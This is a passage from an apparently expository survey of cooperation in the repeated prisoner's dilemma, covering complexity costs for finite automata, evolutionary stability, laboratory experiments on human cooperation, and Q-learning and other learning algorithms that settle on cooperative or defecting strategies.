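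The modified ordering therefore suits populations in which mutants keep arriving and the complexity cost of each state is almost zero. The standard ordering suits populations in which mutants are so rare that even a tiny saving in complexity matters more than payoffs against them. It also follows ordinary expected-utility reasoning and always selects an equilibrium.

Schlag objects to lexicographic costs in any model of gradual change. Mutants become rarer but never disappear, so two machines almost never earn exactly the same payoff, and complexity, which counts only when payoffs tie, would hardly ever matter. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, makes a related criticism of a coordination game in which players can talk before they play and have a lexicographic aversion to lying. There, too, the prediction of efficient play comes from the sudden jump in preferences, not from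 the small costs themselves.

### Costs that are small but positive

*Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (Cooper, 1996) replaces the lexicographic costs in Binmore and Samuelson's model with finite ones. The model then no longer predicts full cooperation, and a folk theorem returns. If the cost per state is small enough, neutrally stable strategies can come close to any average payoff between P and R. Cooper attributed this to the positive costs. Volij replies that the change of stability test is responsible, because neutral stability in its standard form gives a folk theorem with lexicographic costs too. Cooper's result also differs from Volij's own because neutral stability allows ties with look-alikes.

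Van Veelen and García extend Cooper's theorem to games with an uncertain end. Their stable machines defect for the first n rounds, then cooperate, and return to the start if the partner defects. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two such machines average 1 + 2δⁿ per round before complexity costs. At δ = 0.9, this is 2.8 with one opening defection and 1.7 with ten, and both machines are neutrally stable if the complexity cost per state is low enough. These populations remain open to indirect invasion, because machines that behave the same but don't punish defection can drift in, and ALLD can then invade.

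Schlag modelled how such populations change over time, with a machine's share growing when it earns more than the population average. ALLD is the only single machine that can recover from every sufficiently small group of mutants, but the group has to be very small when players are patient. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, machines that cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever can take over from ALLD once their share exceeds (1 − δ + k)/(4δ − 1). At δ = 0.99 and k = 0.005, this is about 0.5 per cent.

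Tat-for-Tit can withstand larger groups if a few machines exploit the toothless ones. Schlag considers a machine that defects in the second round to test its partner. It exploits toothless machines forever but settles into cooperation with Tat-for-Tit. At the same values of δ and k, testing is advantageous once toothless machines exceed about 0.7 per cent of the look-alikes, so a few exploiters keep the toothless machines rare. If some exploiters are present, players are patient, and the cost of a state is less than the loss from one round of cooperating with a defector, the population returns to Tat-for-Tit and a look-alike that also punishes, even when other machines make up almost an eighth of the population. This margin does not vanish as δ approaches 1 and k approaches 0, whereas ALLD's does.

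Van Veelen and García prove that ALLD is the only ESS at any positive cost. Any single mutant also earns less than ALLD while its share of the population is below a threshold, which is about 5.6 per cent with T = 4 and δ = 0.9, however small the cost. Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which can let cooperators into a population of defectors, is neutral there only when states have no cost. At k = 0.001, it earns 0.998 per round among defectors, while ALLD earns 0.999. In a modest population, though, chance can easily outweigh a difference this small.

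Simulated populations do leave ALLD through almost neutral mutants of this kind. Van Veelen and García ran simulations with costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero per state, and cooperation rises toward the cost-free level as costs fall. At a fixed cost, larger populations cooperate less because chance affects them less. In the version published in 2019, van Veelen and García conclude that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its cost-free level, depending on the cost and population size.

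In the never-ending game, TFT players earn more than ALLD players once their share of the population exceeds k/(R − P), or 0.5 per cent at k = 0.01. That is less than one individual in a population of 100 but 50 in a population of 10,000, and 50 mutants seldom appear together. Low costs and small populations therefore favour the paths into cooperation that the modified test emphasises, while high costs and large populations favour ALLD, as the standard test predicts. In the simulations, cooperation is already close to zero at a cost of 0.1 per state.

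As costs approach zero, however, cooperation stays below the 100 per cent that the modified test would suggest. An unused punishing state then costs almost nothing, so machines that cooperate only part of the time and threaten permanent defection last about as long as they would without costs.

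## What people and algorithms learn to play

Evolution changes a population's mix of strategies according to what each strategy actually earns. A learner is a single player who changes strategy based on beliefs or estimates formed in the rounds they happen to have played.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) model players who each start with a belief about the other's strategy, play a best reply to it, and update it by Bayes' rule after every round. Their theorem assumes that any set of histories with positive probability under the real strategies also has positive probability under each player's belief. Players meet this condition if each gives some probability, however small, to the other's real strategy. With probability 1, they then come to predict each other's moves almost perfectly, and their play gets arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

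The condition is demanding, because there are uncountably many strategies and no belief can give positive probability to all of them. Even when it holds, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players approach. Suppose each player expects the other to use either ALLD or grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If both are almost sure the other will use ALLD, they both defect, but if both think the other is likely to use grim trigger, they both cooperate. In either case, both players see what they expected and have no reason to change.

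### How many cooperators it takes

The belief at which a player switches from ALLD to grim trigger is easy to calculate. These are the average payoffs per round, with later rounds weighted by δ:

| | Against grim | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | R | (1 − δ)S + δP |
| ALLD | (1 − δ)T + δP | P |

Against a grim player, grim earns R − (1 − δ)T − δP more than ALLD. Against a defector, it earns (1 − δ)(P − S) less. If the other player uses grim with probability p, the two strategies do equally well when p times the gain equals (1 − p) times the loss. Solving for p gives the threshold

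p* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [R − (1 − δ)T − δP + (1 − δ)(P − S)].

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5, but at that point p* is 1, so a player would have to be certain of meeting a cooperator. The threshold falls to 0.5 at δ = 0.6, 0.2 at δ = 0.75 and about 0.06 (one seventeenth) at δ = 0.9. One seventeenth is also the share of the population that TFT players need to outearn defectors, because TFT and grim play identically against ALLD and against themselves. The same threshold therefore applies to the share of cooperators in a population and to a single learner's belief about the chance of meeting one.

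The payoff S, which a cooperator gets from a defector, affects p* but not whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Grim is an equilibrium when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). S is absent from this condition because a player who is sure of meeting a cooperator never expects to receive it. If people are unsure about their partners, a lower S should make them cooperate less. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when p* is below one half, which means that grim does better than ALLD against a partner who is equally likely to use either.

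### Cooperation in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested these ideas on 266 New York University undergraduates in 18 sessions. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the match would continue. When a match ended, everyone got a new randomly chosen partner, so each student played between 23 and 77 matches. In all treatments T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, with each point worth 0.6 cents. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a match, and the estimated shares of ALLD and TFT once they were experienced:

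| δ | R | p* | Cooperation, first match | Cooperation, all matches | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | none | 34% | 10% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% | 78% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% | 53% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% | 0% | 56% |

In the first treatment, cooperation is not an equilibrium, and it almost disappeared. In four of the other five, comparing cooperation in the first match with the threshold p* correctly predicts the direction of change. Cooperation fell where it started below the threshold and rose in the two treatments with δ = 0.75 where it started above. The exception is δ = 0.5 with R = 48, where cooperation declined even though 57 per cent cooperated at first, well above the threshold of 38 per cent.

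Experience widened the gaps in cooperation between treatments. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared matches that began in the first ten rounds of a session with matches that began after 110 rounds. Where cooperation was risk dominant, cooperation in the first round of a match rose from 47 to 71 per cent. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 per cent. But in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, it was lower in the last match than in the first.

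Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that their results contradict theories such as Volij's, which predict defection even among very patient players, as well as theories that predict cooperation whenever it is an equilibrium. Their evidence against theories like Volij's is weaker, because his learners may need a very long time to reach ALLD and a session stopped after about 50 minutes. They also fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 matches. With δ = 0.75 and R = 48, cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. But the model includes only ALLD and TFT, and omits ALLC, the strategy through which Volij's players move from TFT to defection.

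### What a larger body of experiments adds

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016 manuscript, published 2018), combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 treatments. By the fifteenth match, 53 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17 per cent where it was not. The figures were 63 per cent where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 per cent where it was not.

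Early experiments found that a higher continuation probability (δ) barely increased cooperation, probably because each subject played only one match per treatment. Using payoffs from one of those experiments, the survey estimates that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first match and by 61 points in the fifteenth. People therefore seem to learn the value of a long relationship by playing, even when they know from the start how likely the game is to continue.

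The survey also confirms that S matters. Two treatments had a δ of 0.875 and similar gains from defecting on a cooperator, but in one of them the loss from cooperating with a defector was about ten times as large. The larger loss raised p* from about 0.05 to 0.35, though cooperation was still risk dominant in both treatments. In the first round of the seventh match, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated when the loss was small and only about a third when it was large.

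Chance also affects how much people cooperate. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, although they were usually facing someone new. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five. A few early encounters can therefore lead groups that start near p* to very different levels of cooperation.

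### The strategies people use

Researchers see subjects' moves but not their strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore chose six candidate strategies, allowed for occasional errors, and estimated the mix that made the observed moves most likely. This method can mislead if the list omits a popular strategy, because its share is counted toward a similar one on the list. Still, in their survey, ALLD, TFT and grim together account for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments with estimates, including six in which subjects wrote out their strategies.

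WSLS wins many evolutionary simulations, but its estimated share in the 2011 experiment was 2 per cent in one treatment and zero in the other five. This may be because the computer carried out every move as the student chose it, which left few mistakes for WSLS to repair. Instability cannot explain the low shares, because WSLS met its equilibrium condition in three of the six treatments.

Raw choices also suggest that few people play WSLS. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, pooled 161 sessions with 2,612 participants. After a round of mutual cooperation, players cooperated again 97 per cent of the time. After mutual defection, when WSLS would always cooperate, they cooperated only 5 per cent of the time. Many of those cases come from persistent defectors, but a sizeable group of WSLS players would still have raised the figure much higher.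 When one player had cooperated and the other had defected, each cooperated in the next round about a third of the time.

These rates imply that people are poor at restoring cooperation after it breaks down. The model estimates that each player cooperates with probability 0.355 after a mismatch. Two such players have a 13 per cent chance of both cooperating in the next round and a 42 per cent chance of both defecting; otherwise they are mismatched again. About a quarter of such pairs therefore reach mutual cooperation before mutual defection, whereas two WSLS players would soon return to mutual cooperation.

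### Predicting cooperation from a simple learning rule

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use these reactions as fixed rules in a model where players learn only whether to cooperate in the first round of a match. The model rescales payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0, and gives the probability of opening with cooperation as

1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + e))).

Here Δ is the amount by which δ exceeds the level at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, and e is the player's experience, which starts at zero. After each match, e rises by λ times the total payoff if the player opened with C, and falls by the same amount if they opened with D. The estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

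When T = 3, S = −2 and δ = 0.8, Δ is zero and a new player opens with cooperation 43 per cent of the time. Five rounds of mutual cooperation raise this to 66 per cent. If one player instead defects on a cooperator and both then defect for the rest of the match, both learn to favour defection. The probability of opening with cooperation falls to 31 per cent for the exploiter, who gained by defecting, and to 35 per cent for the victim, who lost by cooperating.

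Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model on sessions they had not used to fit it. Its squared error in predicting average cooperation was 73 per cent lower than that of a constant prediction, about the same improvement as the best machine-learning method achieved. On a range of Δ left out of the fitting data, the improvement was 80 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the best machine-learning method. The model therefore seems to capture something general about how people adjust, although it ignores differences between individuals.

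First-round cooperation tends to fall during a session when Δ is negative and to rise when Δ is above 0.15. With the standard payoffs, those limits correspond to δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.75. Between these limits, sessions still varied widely after 10,000 simulated matches, with the middle 90 per cent ranging from no cooperation to 79 per cent. In this range, the parameters of the game do not select an equilibrium, and the outcome depends largely on who happened to meet whom.

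### Q-learning with a memory of one round

Economists also study learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, partly because sellers now use such algorithms to set prices. A common choice is Q-learning, in which the learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future payoff from each move in each situation. A learner that remembers only the last round has four situations (the possible outcomes of that round) and two moves, so it keeps eight estimates. After each round, it updates the estimate for the move it just made, shifting it part of the way towards the sum of the payoff received and δ times the highest estimate in the new situation. It usually plays the move with the higher estimate, but with a small probability it explores by trying the other one.

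Memory makes conditional cooperation possible. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that learners without memory have no equilibrium in which they assign cooperation a higher value than defection. With a memory of one round, a learner facing a copy of itself can settle on always defect, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, but not on tit-for-tat.

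Bertrand and colleagues prove that such learners can move from ALLD to WSLS. Take T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.6, and leave out exploration:

1. Both players defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5, the value of receiving 1 forever. If the untested estimate for cooperating there started above 2.5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both players cooperate.
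2. The learner still prefers to defect after mutual cooperation, so play alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 4.375, the value of that alternation.
3. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 4.375, it becomes the higher one and the players keep cooperating. They still defect after any mismatch, so they are now playing WSLS.

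The learner must therefore start out optimistic about cooperation, but only within limits. Its initial estimate for cooperating must be below 4.375 after mutual defection and below 7.5, the value of permanent cooperation, after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to learners that explore, provided they explore rarely and change their estimates in small steps. When the learners explored with probability 0.2, none of the 100 runs at each step size led to cooperation. The theorem also assumes the equilibrium condition for WSLS, which the standard payoffs never meet.

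A more serious limitation is that one set of estimates controls both players. Without exploration, the players always make the same move as each other, so neither exploits the other. The risk of cooperating alone, which p* measures, therefore never arises on the path the proof follows. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on shared estimates, and point to earlier simulations in which separate learners still played WSLS most of the time.

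### Separate learners that never stop exploring

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) give each player its own estimates. They also keep exploration constant, because critics had argued that cooperation among Q-learners might be an artefact of exploration that fades away. The players therefore never settle permanently, so the question is how much time they spend at each pair of strategies.

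Players leave an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates, which happens more easily when the estimates are close. At ALLD, the gap reflects what a player loses by cooperating once, P − S. At WSLS, it reflects what a player loses by defecting once, which is R − P in the next round minus the immediate gain of T − R. When exploration is very rare, WSLS should therefore outlast ALLD if

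δ(R − P) > (T − R) + (P − S).

More exploration makes the condition stricter. Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full version on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. Its predictions of whether cooperation or defection would dominate scored between 0.85 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The Grim strategy was practically absent.

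This condition is much harder to meet than risk dominance. With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 3 and the left-hand side is always below 2, so ALLD should dominate however patient the learners are. The condition also fails in the laboratory treatment with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where students cooperated in 61 per cent of first rounds. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues compared algorithms and people directly and found a similar difference. Largely the same factors raised cooperation in both, but the algorithms tended to use different strategies and cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky or not an equilibrium.

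Other learning algorithms often fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learners frequently ended up defecting, including some that repeatedly adjust their strategy in whatever direction raises their own payoff. These results need not conflict with the cooperative ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that because the folk theorem allows almost any outcome, a report that learners cooperated describes the algorithm more than the game. Some apparent differences between algorithms are actually due to different values of δ. If cooperation is an equilibrium only when δ is at least 0.5, that threshold can explain why an experiment finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6.

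### Choosing the learning rule

A designer can also build a learning rule that favours cooperation. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study players who, like Kalai and Lehrer's, hold beliefs about each other's strategies and respond almost optimally to those beliefs. Occasionally, a player tests its belief against the observed moves and draws a new one at random if the test fails. If the belief passes, the player may still draw a new one, but it is less likely to do so when it expects a higher payoff.

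The probability of this exploration is ξ raised to the power f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the expected payoff and f is any positive increasing function. Suppose f(V) is the average payoff per round and ξ is 0.01. With the standard payoffs, a player in mutual defection explores with probability 0.01, and one in mutual cooperation with probability 0.000001. Both outcomes can be equilibria, but players are far more likely to leave mutual defection.

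Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ and the testing errors shrink, players spend almost all their time near equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. In a prisoner's dilemma with patient players and 2R > T + S, this suggests mutual cooperation. The result depends on players exploring less when they are doing well. Giving the players different functions f changes which equilibrium they reach, and can favour the player who is quicker to abandon an unsatisfactory outcome.

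If learning rules lead to different payoffs, selection can act on the rules. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) find that learning rules aimed only at the learner's own payoff are unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. When evolution acts on long-run payoffs, it favours rules that also give weight to the partner's payoff. Two selfish learners can lead each other to a poor outcome, but a learner who cares about the partner's payoff can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish partner.

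That result concerns learners who stay together long enough to influence each other. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) shows that selfish learning can have the opposite outcome when players meet many partners briefly. In large populations where players have some choice of partner, it can lead to the best possible payoffs in repeated social dilemmas, and the number of learning steps each player needs stays finite as the population grows.
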